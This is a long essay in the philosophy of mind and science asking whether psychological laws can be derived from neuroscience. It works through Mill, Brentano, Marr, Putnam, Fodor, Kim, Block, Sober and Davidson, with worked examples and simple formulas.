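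Mill had two answers. The first was that people can attend to several things at once, and he cited the Scottish philosopher William Hamilton on this point. He granted that attention weakens when divided, which he thought made self-observation difficult but not impossible. The second was that people can study a mental act through memory just after it happens, while the impression is still fresh. He believed that most of our best knowledge of our own thinking comes this way.

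A better answer is that we can remember mental events afterwards instead of observing them as they happen. Someone who tries to watch herself do a long multiplication may well lose her place, as Comte would expect, but afterwards she can often say that she carried the three and then forgot to add it. Such memories may be enough to establish the order of mental events. The woman on the staircase, for example, needs only to remember that her thought of breakfast came after the smell of coffee.

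The philosopher Franz Brentano (1838–1917) conceded more to Comte than Mill did. Feest explains in *The Continuing Relevance of 19th-Century Philosophy of Psychology* that Brentano distinguished inner perception, our immediate awareness of our own mental states, from inner observation, which means deliberately examining a state while having it. He thought inner perception infallible but inner observation impossible, because the examining would distort the state. He concluded that psychologists should question people about their experiences afterwards. He knew that memory can deceive, but replied that all scientific observation is fallible and that fallible observations are better than none.

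Mill may also have misunderstood the objection. Scharff (1995), in *Mill versus Comte on Interior Observation*, argues that Comte was attacking a metaphysical procedure modelled on Descartes' meditations, and that Mill thought he was attacking the ordinary introspection of empirical psychologists. If so, Mill was defending a practice that Comte had not meant to rule out.

Even if introspection were impossible, psychologists could still observe what people and animals do, as Comte recommended. Mill asked how anyone could interpret the signs of other people's thoughts without first learning from her own case what they mean. This is a good question about experiences such as the smell of coffee, but it matters less for the mice, because an experimenter can measure how long a mouse freezes without deciding what it feels. She may still be relying on her own case when she calls the freezing "fear".

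### Sulphuric acid

Mill's remaining argument concerns complex states of mind, such as beliefs, desires and moral feelings. He thinks that simple ideas sometimes combine, much as chemical elements do, into something that does not resemble them. When the seven colours of the spectrum appear in quick succession, a viewer sees white. Mill says that the colours generate the white but that the white does not consist of them. The idea of an orange, in his view, does consist of simpler ideas, because anyone who thinks about it can pick out the colour, the shape, the taste and the smell.

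Mill argued that even if psychologists proved that all beliefs arise from simple ideas by this sort of mental chemistry, they would still have to study beliefs directly to find out how one belief produces another, or what people accept as evidence. Similarly, he said, a chemist cannot deduce the properties of sulphuric acid from those of oxygen and sulphur without examining the acid.

If this limit is permanent, it supports the strongest reading, that some laws cannot be derived even in principle. But Mill's example showed only what chemists of his time could not do. In the 1920s physicists worked out the laws that govern electrons in atoms, and chemists now use these laws to calculate the shapes of molecules, the strengths of their bonds and much about how they react. The calculations need approximations, and chemists still check them against measurements. So Mill's example now fits the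 reading that some laws cannot be derived in practice better than it fits the strongest reading.

Another difficulty with using Mill's acid example against neuroscience is that it relates things at the same level. Sulphur, oxygen and the acid are all substances, and the simple ideas and beliefs Mill compared them with are all mental. Chemists succeeded by moving to a lower level, where they could explain both the elements and the acid with one theory. A reductionist would expect neuroscientists to explain both simple ideas and beliefs in terms of nerve cells, and Mill's argument gives her no reason to think that they will fail.

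Mill conceded that the laws of mind may derive from "laws of animal life". He considered the effects of bodily changes on mental sequences one of the most important subjects in psychology. He also thought that instincts probably depend on the brain as directly as sensations do, since nobody had suggested even a plausible psychological explanation of instincts.

Elsewhere he advised against assuming a direct bodily influence too quickly. A person with more sensitive nerves may desire a pleasure more strongly than someone else does. Her nerves may affect the desire only indirectly, by making the pleasure itself more intense. Her idea of the pleasure will then also be more intense, and the stronger desire will follow by the ordinary laws of mind. Someone who knew only that her nerves were unusual would miss this psychological part of the explanation.

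### Brentano's reply to Horwicz and Maudsley

In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), Brentano defended direct study against two writers who wanted to base psychology on physiology. Rancurello translated the book into English in *Brentano's Empirical Psychology* (1966).

One of the two was the German philosopher Adolf Horwicz. He accepted that people can get a rough overview of mental life from their own consciousness, but he expected physiologists to discover the simplest elements of the mind and show how everything else develops from them. He reasoned that every mental process has a material basis, so a complete survey of that basis would miss no mental process.

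Brentano answered that living things depend on chemistry at every moment, yet physiologists have to examine organisms, not just their chemistry, to learn how to classify them and what each organ does. This comparison has some of the same weakness as Mill's acid, because biologists have since explained a good deal of heredity chemically. But they knew what they had to explain because earlier biologists had bred plants and animals and recorded what the offspring were like.

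Brentano's criticism of Horwicz's results was more damaging. Horwicz thought that the soul digests the impressions it receives from the nerves, much as the body digests food. He also argued that mental activity divides into knowing and desiring because some nerves carry sensations and others control movement. Brentano pointed out that this argument works only if knowing belongs to the sensory nerves and desiring to the motor nerves, whereas many physiologists placed both in the same nerve centres. Horwicz had taken a division that psychologists already used and found something in the nervous system to match it. In *Horwicz comme recenseur*, a French translation of an 1875 rejoinder, Brentano (2017) reports that Horwicz then said he attached no value to the comparison with digestion and gave physiology only a preparatory role in his method. If that was his view, he and Brentano no longer disagreed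 about much.

The British psychiatrist Henry Maudsley made a stronger case, arguing that people are conscious of too little of their mental life to build a science on it. At any moment they can call to mind only a tiny fraction of what they know, and they are unaware of the blood supply that keeps the brain working or of how alcohol in the blood disturbs the brain. He cited a servant girl who, in a fever, recited long passages of Hebrew she did not understand but had once heard a clergyman read aloud. Maudsley concluded that only physiologists could explain how the mind stores such things.

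Brentano replied that people had known these facts without physiology. Aristotle had discussed lasting habits and dispositions, and everybody knew what wine does to thinking. But Brentano accepted much of the rest. In Rancurello's translation, he agrees that psychologists working alone can find only empirical laws, which have exceptions, and that the truly fundamental laws of mental succession require physiological facts. If physiologists knew what happens in the brain between one thought and the next, they could explain why a psychological law holds and specify when it will fail. A psychologist without this knowledge can say only that it "ordinarily" holds.

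He compared such laws to Kepler's, which were valuable even though they were not perfectly accurate and nobody could explain them before Newton. He also thought it too early to mix physiology into psychology, because psychologists had so few useful, established facts about the brain that they would have to fill the gaps with guesses.

Feest explains why Brentano could make these concessions, which may seem to give Maudsley most of what he wanted, by distinguishing two ways a science can be independent. It can have its own explanations or its own methods. Brentano largely gave up independent explanations for psychology but kept independent methods. He thought that no physiologist could arrive at psychology's categories from physiology alone, and that psychologists need inner perception to describe what anyone is trying to explain.

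### Feathers and flight

Neuroscientists now have far more data than Horwicz or Maudsley did, but Krakauer and colleagues argue that in most cases researchers should still analyse behaviour before they study the neurons behind it. Krakauer later told the podcast host Jim Rutt that they use "behaviour" to mean, roughly, what an animal does in pursuit of its goals, preferably in conditions like its natural ones.

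Their framework comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in *Vision* (1982) that a system such as the brain can be understood at three levels:

- Computation: what problem the system solves, and why.
- Algorithm: the rules or steps by which it solves the problem.
- Implementation: the physical parts that carry out those steps.

Marr compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand flight by studying only feathers. A bird's problem is to fly, and it solves this by flapping its wings, which have feathers. He thought it much harder to work out the steps that solve a problem from the parts that carry them out than from an analysis of the problem.

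Krakauer and colleagues give the example of barn owls, which can tell in the dark whether a sound comes from the left or the right. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly earlier. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that signals from the two ears travel along lines that delay them by different amounts, to detectors that respond only when both signals arrive together. Which detector responds depends on where the sound came from. Researchers later looked for these delay lines and detectors in the barn owl's brain and largely confirmed the model. Krakauer and colleagues find it hard to imagine that anyone would have understood the circuit so well by recording from it and staining it without such a theory.

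They make a similar argument about Parkinson's disease. Patients move slowly because they have lost cells that produce dopamine, a chemical that neurons use to signal to one another, and medication that raises dopamine temporarily restores some of their speed. But the loss of dopamine does not itself explain why patients are slow, since they might be unable to move faster or might in some sense not be motivated to. Experiments on patients' movements suggested that the disease alters how they weigh effort against accuracy, so that they lose an implicit motivation to move fast. Other researchers then designed similar experiments for mice. They found cells whose activity tracked the vigour of the animals' movements, and suppressing those cells reduced it.

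Marr's earlier work is another example. Before he developed the three levels, he thought researchers could work out how people learn from errors in movement by examining circuits in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. This taught them a good deal about the circuits. But careful experiments on behaviour later showed that people adapt their movements through several kinds of learning at once, even though the combined result can look like a single kind.

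These cases only partly support Krakauer and colleagues' advice about the order of research. We cannot know how research on the barn owl would have gone without Jeffress, and he was not reasoning from behaviour alone, because his proposal already described parts that a nervous system might contain. Parkinson's patients also benefited from the discovery about dopamine before anyone had analysed why they moved slowly, although Krakauer and colleagues would say that knowing how to change something differs from understanding it.

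They conclude that researchers will find it very hard to get from neurons to behaviour without studying behaviour first. They support this with a study in which standard neuroscience methods failed to reveal how a microprocessor works. Of the three readings, their argument best supports "not in practice". It gives no reason to think that a psychological law could not be derived once researchers had analysed the behaviour and found the circuit.

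### A guide to discovery

A reductionist can accept nearly all of this and say that people discover what needs explaining through direct study, then explain it with neural laws. On this view, psychologists guide the search but do not end up with a separate body of law. Horwicz held an early version of this view. He thought introspection might help people find their way before physiologists did the real work. Even Bickle, according to Krakauer and colleagues, concedes Marr's point that recording from neurons describes their activity without explaining what it does.

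One of Krakauer and colleagues' own examples helps the reductionist. When birds fly in a flock, each bird can be described as following simple rules, such as steering towards the average heading of its neighbours. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody could find this rule by dissecting birds. An observer has to watch the flock, guess at the rules and test them in a simulation. But when the simulation succeeds, the observer has derived the flock's movement from rules for individual birds, even though she had to study the flock directly to find the derivation.

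The reply is less successful against Mill's argument about matching, because a derivation still depends on the evidence for its premises after it has been found. The CREB experiments, for instance, would no longer be evidence about memory if the psychologists' tests turned out to measure how restless the mice were. So direct study supplies part of the evidence for any derivation, as well as helping people find it.

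That still does not mean psychology has laws that neuroscientists cannot derive. In Feest's terms, a science can have its own indispensable methods while the explanations come from another science. To show that psychological laws could never be derived, Mill would have had to show that nobody could ever write the bridge principles, and he did not try. But neuroscientists who had the bridge principles would still need psychologists. If they deduced from facts about nerve cells that people forget names faster than faces, somebody would still have to check this by showing people faces, telling them the names, and testing them a week later.

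## The case that psychology uses kinds neuroscience lacks

In the 1960s and 1970s the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor came close to arguing that nobody could ever write the bridge principles, a claim Mill had not made. Putnam had defended reduction with Oppenheim in 1958, but by 1967 he was arguing that pain is not a physical state of the brain. Fodor extended the argument to every science above basic physics. Both thought that psychologists' groupings of events cut across those of neuroscientists, so a term such as "pain" may have no neural counterpart.

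### Pain in an octopus

Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, asks what someone would have to find to show that pain is a brain state. They would need a physical and chemical state that every creature is in when it feels pain and at no other time. Mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrials that feel pain would all have to be capable of this state, and creatures that cannot feel pain would have to be incapable of it.

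Putnam accepted that octopuses and mammals might have evolved the same brain state for pain, just as they evolved almost identical eyes from different kinds of cell. But on the theory he opposed, every psychological state is a brain state, so a single exception would refute it. He thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that some term, perhaps "hungry", applies to both a mammal and an octopus even though the physical state differs between them.

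The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Different physical kinds can realize the same mental kind, at least in some cases.
2. If different physical kinds can realize a mental kind, it is not identical to any one of them.
3. So some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

A physical state realizes a mental state if a creature has the mental state by virtue of being in the physical one. Philosophers call the situation in line 1 multiple realization. The argument is valid, but line 1 is an empirical claim, and Putnam offered little evidence for it beyond its plausibility.

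Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state, defined by its place in a table. For each state a creature can be in and each combination of sensory inputs, the table lists how likely each next state and each movement is. It leaves out what the states are made of. Putnam suggested that a creature capable of pain needs sense organs that signal damage, preferences that rank those signals very low, and some ability to learn from experience. He remarked that even a body joined to an immaterial soul could fit such a table. On this view, pain is a functional kind, a category defined by what its members do, like "mousetrap".

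Putnam hoped that psychologists would find laws that hold across species. He pointed out that nobody would call an animal thirsty unless its behaviour seemed directed at drinking, so all thirsty animals must have something in common in how they are organized. This is a weak reason to expect interesting laws. If we only call animals thirsty when they try to drink, the law that thirsty animals try to drink mostly reflects how we use the word "thirsty".

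David Lewis replied to Putnam in 1969 that identities hold within a domain. Someone who says that the winning lottery number is 03 and someone who says that it is 61 can both be right if one means this week and the other last week. In the same way, pain might be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Patricia Churchland, Clifford Hooker and others supported Lewis with temperature, the standard example of a reduction. They held that temperature is the average energy of the molecules' motion only in gases. It is something different in a solid, where the molecules can only vibrate in place, and even a vacuum, which contains no molecules, can have a temperature.

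Jaegwon Kim developed Lewis's reply into a theory of local reduction, in which each bridge principle applies only to creatures with a certain structure. If $H$ stands for "this creature has a human nervous system", $M$ for "it is in pain" and $A$ for some neural state, then the bridge principle is

$$H \rightarrow (M \leftrightarrow A)$$

An octopus would need a different principle, with a different neural state in place of $A$. Kim accepted that the relevant structures would probably be narrower than species.

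Local reduction would be enough for many of the laws that psychologists care about. Mill stated his laws of association for human minds, so a neuroscientist who derived them for humans would have succeeded even though octopuses work differently. But if the neural state behind a thought differs between two people, or in one person before and after an injury, the principle may have to apply to just one person at one time. A derivation from it would then cover one habit of one person, as in the coffee example, rather than a law.

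Physicists also have a general definition of temperature, which Lewis's reply does not need. It is based on how a system's entropy changes as it takes in energy, and it covers gases, solids and radiation. So states that differ greatly in microscopic detail can still share a physical property. Neuroscientists might find a similar shared property for pain, perhaps in how cells are organized rather than in their chemistry.

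### A square peg

Putnam gave another argument in 1975, about explanation. Sober (1999) describes it in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*. A board has a square hole one inch wide and a round hole one inch across. A cubical peg with edges fifteen-sixteenths of an inch long goes through the square hole but not the round one, because each face of the peg measures about 1.33 inches diagonally.

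A physicist could in principle deduce the same result from the positions and motions of every particle in the peg and the board. Putnam thought this deduction would either fail to explain the result or explain it terribly, because it would bury the shapes and sizes under irrelevant detail. The geometric explanation also applies to pegs of any rigid material. Lugg's *Putnam on reductionism* quotes an earlier paper in which Putnam made the more general point that we may be able to deduce what a system does from its particles without being able to explain it that way.

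Putnam grants the deduction in his peg example but objects that it is a poor explanation. A reductionist who wants only the deduction can agree with him, so the example does not show that psychological laws cannot be derived from neural laws.

Sober does not accept the complaint either. He says that someone who tells us more than we want to know has still explained what we asked about. It would be a mistake to say that the peg fits because it is green, since its colour has no effect, but its particles do have one. The peg would still have fitted if its particles had been different and its shape the same, just as it would still have fitted if it had been red. But this test cannot show that the shape is the real cause, because we would also have to ask what would have happened if the shape had been different and every particle the same, and that combination is impossible.

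He also gives a case in which the details are worth having. Suppose that all cigarette smoke contains one of two carcinogens, $A_1$ or $A_2$, and that half of smokers inhale each. If $A_1$ gives a smoker a 10 per cent chance of lung cancer and $A_2$ gives her a 30 per cent chance (the figures are invented), then

$$\Pr(\text{cancer} \mid \text{smoking}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3) = 0.2$$

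The general law that smokers have a 20 per cent chance of lung cancer is true and covers every smoker. A doctor who knows which of two carcinogens a patient inhaled can predict that patient's risk more accurately, and the two carcinogens might even cause tumours that need different treatment. Sober concludes that breadth and depth are both virtues of an explanation, and that preferring one to the other is a matter of taste.

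The choice between the two explanations is more than a matter of taste, because what we want to know often decides which is better. Someone who wonders whether a plastic peg would fit needs the geometry, and an oncologist choosing a drug needs the chemistry. This still supports Sober against Putnam, since neither kind of explanation is better for every purpose.

### Money and Gresham's law

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, made the case against reduction in terms of laws. A special science is any science other than basic physics, such as economics or psychology. Fodor says that to reduce a law of a special science we need three things to be laws:

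$$
\begin{aligned}
S_1 &\rightarrow S_2 && \text{(law of the special science)}\\
S_1 &\leftrightarrow P_1, \quad S_2 \leftrightarrow P_2 && \text{(bridge laws)}\\
P_1 &\rightarrow P_2 && \text{(physical law)}
\end{aligned}
$$

This follows the pattern of the coffee derivation, except that Nagel asked for well-supported bridge principles, while Fodor requires them to be laws, and he thinks that laws connect only natural kinds. For him, a natural kind is roughly a category that appears in the laws of some science. Things that somebody has moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower form a legitimate category, but no science has a law about them. Fodor admits that he is defining kinds by laws and laws by kinds, and that he does not know how to avoid this circularity.

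Fodor's main example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. Roughly, people spend the money they think is worth less and keep the better money. Fodor accepts that every payment is a physical event that obeys the laws of physics. But some people pay with strings of wampum, the shell beads of Native Americans, others with dollar bills and others by signing a cheque. A physical description that covered all of these would be a long list joined by "or". It would also have to include every form of payment that people could invent, because a bridge law has to hold for possible cases as well as actual ones. Fodor says it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if the list matched a kind in physics.

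Jerry Fodor expected that psychology's kinds would not match those of neuroscience. In 1974 he saw no firm evidence of more than a rough match between types of psychological state and types of neural state. He also thought it increasingly likely that machines could have psychological states. A machine without neurons would have no neural states, so no bridge law linking psychological states to neural ones could cover it.

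Fodor held that each mental event is a physical event, a view he called token physicalism. A woman's thought of breakfast on Monday is some event in her brain, and so is her thought of breakfast on Tuesday, but the two events need not be of the same neural kind, just as a payment in wampum and a payment by cheque need not be of the same physical kind. He believed that many physiological psychologists were committed to reduction because they had confused it with token physicalism, which is a weaker view.

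Fodor argued that special sciences such as psychology exist because of how the world is arranged, so better instruments would not make them redundant. If psychological categories cut across neural ones, we would still need psychology even if brains were outside our skulls and we could watch every cell.

### A list joined by "or"

Robert Richardson objected in 1979 that Nagel's model does not require two-way links between neural and psychological states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that each neural state need only be sufficient for the psychological state. A neuroscientist could then have a separate one-way link to pain from each neural state that realizes it, however many there were.

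Richardson is right about the double arrow, but links from brain to mind are not enough either. As in the coffee example, the derivation also needs a link from mind to brain, and if pain has many realizers this link must contain an "or":

$$
\begin{aligned}
S_1 &\rightarrow (P_1 \text{ or } P_2 \text{ or} \dots \text{or } P_n) && \text{(mind to brain)}\\
P_i &\rightarrow P_i^{*} \quad \text{for each } i && \text{(neural laws)}\\
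P_i^{*} &\rightarrow S_2 \quad \text{for each } i && \text{(brain to mind)}\\
\text{so}\quad S_1 &\rightarrow S_2 && \text{(psychological law)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Fodor considered a version of this argument with double arrows. He agreed that each neural law in it may be a real law and that the reasoning is valid, but he denied that we can join the neural laws into a single law with an "or" on each side. It is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and another that friction produces heat. But he did not think it was a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat. That statement is true, but its two halves are unrelated.

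Sober asks why this should matter. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, and he finds that the deduction makes the psychological law less mysterious, however often the word "or" appears in it. He adds that some ordinary laws look like lists too. Water at a certain pressure boils at any temperature above 100 °C, which means at 101, at 102 and so on. Fodor later said that a list may appear in a bridge law only if it also appears in laws at its own level, as the list of temperatures presumably does. Sober agrees that water boils by the same process at each temperature, whereas the realizers of pain may work by different processes, but he does not see why this difference should prevent anyone from explaining the law.

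Under the definition of derivation used here, Sober's argument is stronger than Fodor's, because the psychological law would follow if somebody could complete the list. Fodor shows at most that some of the linking premises would not themselves be laws.

The derivation does fail if the list of realizers has no end. Fodor thought that people could build equivalent machines out of practically anything, so nobody could list every possible realizer of a psychological state. Sober answers that this changes the argument from a claim about many realizers to a claim about endlessly many. He is right, but Fodor did argue for the larger claim when he said that a bridge law must cover possible cases as well as actual ones. Fodor's argument is therefore much stronger for laws about every possible mind than for laws about the animals that exist.

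The list of possible brain states also helps explain why psychological laws have exceptions. Fodor pointed out that if neither the laws of physics nor the bridge laws have exceptions, the laws of psychology cannot have any, but they obviously do. Suppose that the woman's brain can be in any of a thousand states when she smells coffee, and that 990 of them lead by neural law to a state that realizes the thought of breakfast. The other ten, which occur when she is running for a train, lead to states that do not. The psychological law that smelling coffee makes her think of breakfast then has exceptions, even though every neural law holds.

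This helps the reductionist as much as it helps Fodor. A neuroscientist with the list could derive a hedged law, one that holds only other things being equal, and could also say when it would fail. Brentano had expected physiologists to contribute this. Fodor argues that psychologists should not remove the exceptions by splitting their categories. An economist who replaced "money" with a separate category for each physical form of money might get laws that never fail, but they would no longer be about money.

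### Dialling the last digit

Zenon Pylyshyn gave an example in 1984 of what psychologists would lose if they described people only in physiological terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it. A man in the United States sees a car accident, runs to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. Almost anyone can predict that he will dial another 1, because they know that 911 is the emergency number, that he has probably learned it, and that he wants to call for help.

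A physiologist could trace the signals from the man's eyes to his finger. But another caller may have learned the number from a parent instead of a poster, may have heard the crash instead of seeing it, and may press the keys with her thumb. Each step could happen in endlessly many ways, and the physiological descriptions might have nothing in common. Pylyshyn concluded that a scientist who used only such descriptions would miss a real generalization.

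The example is convincing about the generalization but less so about the individual caller. If a physiologist knew the full state of the man's brain and muscles, and could do the calculation, she should be able to predict the movement of his finger. But she would not know from this that the movement was a call for help, or that the woman using her thumb was doing the same thing.

Sober says that arguments of this sort are about describing what several cases have in common, which is different from explaining it. "Each is a pineapple or a prime number" doesn't tell us what pineapples and prime numbers have in common, and a list of neural states may be just as bad a description of what emergency callers have in common. But once a psychologist has described the pattern, a neuroscientist may still be able to explain why each caller fits it.

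### Jade

The replies so far have tried to show that multiple realization is compatible with reductionism. Kim argued in 1992 that it is incompatible with a separate psychology, and *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block, 1996) sets out his argument. Suppose someone lists every physical state that could realize pain and joins the items with "or". By the laws of nature, a creature is in pain exactly when it is in one of the listed states. Kim asks whether the list picks out a kind.

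The reductionist wins whether or not the list of physical states that can realize pain names a kind. If it does, the bridge law connects a kind to a kind, and Fodor's objection disappears. If it does not, then pain is not a kind either, because "pain" and the list apply to the same creatures in every situation that the laws of nature allow. In that case there are no laws about pain in general, though there may still be laws about human pain, which neuroscientists may be able to reduce locally.

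Kim thought that the list was not a kind, because we cannot generalize from some of its members to the rest. His example was jade, a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a geologist collects a thousand pieces of jade and finds that they are all green, but every piece is jadeite, she lacks good evidence that jade in general is green, because she has learned nothing about nephrite.

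Block adds a medical example. Suppose doctors have records of 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, and ibuprofen helped every one of them. Each of them also has "arthritis or lupus". If the records supported the claim that ibuprofen helps people with arthritis or lupus, they would also support the claim that it helps people with lupus, even though the doctors never examined anyone with lupus.

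In 1997, Fodor replied to Kim that pain differs from jade because only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, while creatures unlike any that exist could feel pain. Block thinks this difference weakens Fodor's case. If the two minerals are too different for us to generalize from one to the other, generalizing across an endless variety of possible creatures should be even harder.

Fodor also argued that we should accept the strongest claim that fits the evidence. The claim that certain states all realize pain, and that pain leads to some effect, is stronger than the claim that each of those states leads to the effect. Sober replies that the two claims do not compete, and that we can always make a claim stronger by adding something irrelevant to it. He adds that a reductionist can explain even the stronger claim with lower-level laws. Neither of Fodor's answers gives a reason to expect that what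 is true of pain in one creature will be true in another, so Kim's dilemma remains largely unresolved.

Block argues that the laws of nature limit the ways of making a thing that does a particular job. He calls this the Disney Principle, because teacups can think in Walt Disney films but not in the real world, where thinking requires a certain amount of structure. Evolution, learning and deliberate design also push different things towards the same solutions. An eye has to carry light to a sensitive surface without scrambling it, so even eyes that evolved separately need a transparent part. If few arrangements can produce pain, then the realizers of pain may have more in common than Kim supposed.

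On this account, how far we can generalize depends on what we want to generalize about. Roger Shepard studied how likely an animal or a person is to treat a new thing like one it already knows. If $d$ measures how different the two things seem to it, the probability is approximately

$$g(d) = e^{-kd}$$

where $k$ is a positive number that sets how quickly it falls. The pattern held for pigeons looking at colours and for people listening to Morse code. Shepard showed that a good engineer would build such a curve into a creature, given some simple assumptions about its needs and surroundings. Block therefore expects other evolved creatures to follow it, whatever their brains are like.

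Block does not expect the same of a fact about toothache. During the Second World War, some pilots in unpressurized planes felt pain in teeth that dentists had worked on without a local anaesthetic, because expanding air in their sinuses brought back the old pain. This probably results from how human nerves happen to be arranged, so a creature with different nerves would probably not have it. He concludes that being a kind is a matter of degree, and that pain may be a kind for some purposes but hardly one for others.

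Block's answer is the best of the replies to Kim, though it depends on facts that nobody had in 1996. He admits that we do not know how narrow the limits on making a mind are. It is also hard to guess which laws evolution would favour. Pain that grabs an animal's attention may often seem useful, for example, but a woman running from a bear on a sprained ankle would do better to ignore it. Shepard's curve may be unusual, since Block thinks that people could have worked it out largely by reasoning about what a well-designed creature would do, and most findings in experimental psychology could not be worked out that way.

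His answer also gives the reductionist some support. If pain's realizers are alike because only a few arrangements can play pain's role, then someone may be able to describe those arrangements without using the word "pain". Whether the description would belong to neuroscience depends on how much abstraction neuroscientists will accept. Most would find Putnam's table of states and inputs too abstract, but they might accept a description of a circuit.

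### If every premise is true

Suppose that Putnam and Fodor are right about all of it. Psychological states have many realizers, the realizers have no neural property in common, and a list joined by "or" is not a kind. Nothing follows about whether the brain is enough to produce behaviour. Sober notes that people who use the argument usually accept that a creature's physical state at any moment settles its mental state at that moment. If so, someone who knew the whole physical state would predict no better by learning the mental state as well:

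$$\Pr(\text{later state} \mid \text{physical and mental state now}) = \Pr(\text{later state} \mid \text{physical state now})$$

But someone who knows only the mental state can usually predict better by learning what realizes it, as the doctor could by learning which carcinogen the smoker inhaled. Sober calls this a kind of reductionism, and Putnam and Fodor have no reason to reject it.

Psychological laws can still be derived from neuroscience, at least for a limited range of creatures. A neuroscientist could derive a law for humans, then another for octopuses, and combine the results. But she could not explain in neural terms alone why she had put those human and octopus states on one list. She would need the psychological term for that, and the term would remain useful as long as scientists kept finding creatures that were not yet on the list.

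Suppose that biologists discover an animal with a nervous system unlike any they have seen. A psychologist who has found Shepard's curve in pigeons and people has some reason to expect it in the new animal. A neuroscientist who has derived the curve separately from pigeon and human brains has no neural reason to expect it, because her derivations do not apply to the new nervous system. If the psychologist's prediction holds for one unfamiliar animal after another, psychology has a kind that neuroscience lacks, as Fodor argues. If such predictions are no more reliable than guesses about the colour of nephrite based on samples of jadeite, Kim is right that there is no general law to derive.

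## Explaining the mind without deriving laws

Fodor and Kim disagreed about whether psychology has general laws, but both judged psychology by how its laws relate to those of more basic sciences. Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, and a later group known as the mechanists doubted that this was the right test. Davidson claimed that no strict laws connect the mental with the physical, and used this to argue that mental events are physical. The mechanists hold that scientists explain the mind by finding out how its parts work together, as an engineer explains an engine.

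### Three principles that seem to conflict

Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), starts from three principles:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, or have physical causes. If someone sank the battleship *Bismarck*, for example, that person's decisions helped to cause the sinking.
2. Whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the pair.
3. There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

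A law is strict if it includes every condition that could affect the outcome. A strict law may give only a probability, as long as adding further conditions could not improve the prediction.

The principles seem to conflict. Suppose an officer decides to attack and the decision helps to sink the ship. By the second principle, a strict law covers the decision and the sinking. But the third principle rules out any law of the sort we might expect, under which decisions of a certain kind, in certain conditions, lead to sinkings.

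Davidson's solution is that events cause one another however we describe them, but a law applies to events only under certain descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* illustrates this with a bomb that destroys a bridge. If the explosion was the most newsworthy event of the day, then the day's most newsworthy event caused the bridge to collapse. There is no law that newsworthy events make bridges collapse, but a law may cover the same explosion described in physical terms.

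The officer's decision helped to cause the sinking, so a strict law covers the two events. The third principle implies that this law contains no mental terms, and Davidson thinks that only physics can supply strict laws. So the law must apply to the decision under a physical description, which makes the decision a physical event.

Davidson called his view anomalous monism. It is a monism because every event is physical, and anomalous because no strict law covers mental events described as mental. Like Fodor, he accepted token physicalism. But Fodor's argument against reduction relied on the variety of things that could have a mind, while Davidson's would apply even if there were only one person in the world. Davidson's argument also requires no brain recordings, because we can know that a decision is some physical event without knowing which one.

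### Ascribing beliefs

Davidson admits that his argument for the third principle is not a proof. He begins with the failure of attempts to define beliefs in terms of behaviour. We might say that a man believes there is life on Mars if he answers "Yes" when asked whether there is. But this works only if he understands English, noticed the question and meant his "Yes" as an answer. Each condition we add mentions another mental state, and Davidson thinks we would never finish adding them.

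He thinks the attempt fails because we cannot ascribe beliefs one at a time. Whether a person holds a belief depends on how it fits with her other beliefs, her desires and intentions. To work this out, we have to assume that she is mostly consistent and mostly right. If we took her to be confused about everything, we would have no grounds for saying she believed one thing rather than another.

Davidson compares this with measuring length. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. If our measurements broke this rule, we would suspect the rods or the test, because we could not assign lengths at all without the rule. Rationality plays a similar role when we ascribe beliefs, and he thinks that nothing in physics corresponds to it.

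This is a problem for bridge principles. Suppose a neuroscientist finds that hundreds of people who believe the shops close at six are all in brain state C. One afternoon a woman is in state C, but she tells a friend that the shops close at five, rushes out at half past four and is surprised to find them open at half past five. We would say that she believed they closed at five and that the bridge principle had failed. The neuroscientist could insist that the woman believed they closed at six because she was in state C, but this would be using "belief" for something other than what makes sense of people's words and actions, which Davidson calls changing the subject.

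The example shows which evidence we would trust if the two kinds conflicted, but it does not show that they ever will. State C and the rational pattern might always occur together. Davidson accepts that a physical description might pick out exactly the same events as a mental one, but he says we would have no reason to believe the match was more than roughly true. If the match kept holding in new cases, though, that would seem to be a reason. Physicists have redefined the metre several times and have still been studying length.

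The argument also covers only part of psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it applies to states that can be reasons for one another, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, but not to pains and tickles. It also has little bearing on Mill's laws of association. The smell of coffee makes the woman on the staircase think of breakfast, but it is not her reason for thinking of it, so we can find the law without assuming she is rational.

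### Neuroscience has no strict laws either

Lacking strict laws does not distinguish psychology from neuroscience, because by Davidson's standard neuroscience lacks them too. A neural law such as "state B follows state A" fails if the woman has a stroke or a roof tile falls on her head. Nobody could list every such interference in terms of nerve cells, because some, like the roof tile, come from outside the nervous system. Davidson argues in the same way that there are no strict laws purely about the mind, because too much from outside affects it. His standard separates both sciences from an ideal physics.

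A reductionist can accept Davidson's conclusion that no strict laws link mental and physical events and still attempt a weaker reduction. Davidson allowed hedged laws, which permit exceptions, to link these events. A neuroscientist could therefore try to derive a hedged psychological law from hedged neural laws and hedged bridge principles.

She would have to be careful, because hedges add up. Suppose that the smell of coffee puts the woman's brain into state A 90 per cent of the time, that B follows A 90 per cent of the time, and that B comes with a thought of breakfast 90 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the whole chain works on

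$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.73$$

or 73 per cent of occasions. With ten such links it would work on only 35 per cent. Unless she knows when each premise fails, she may be unable to derive even a law about what usually happens.

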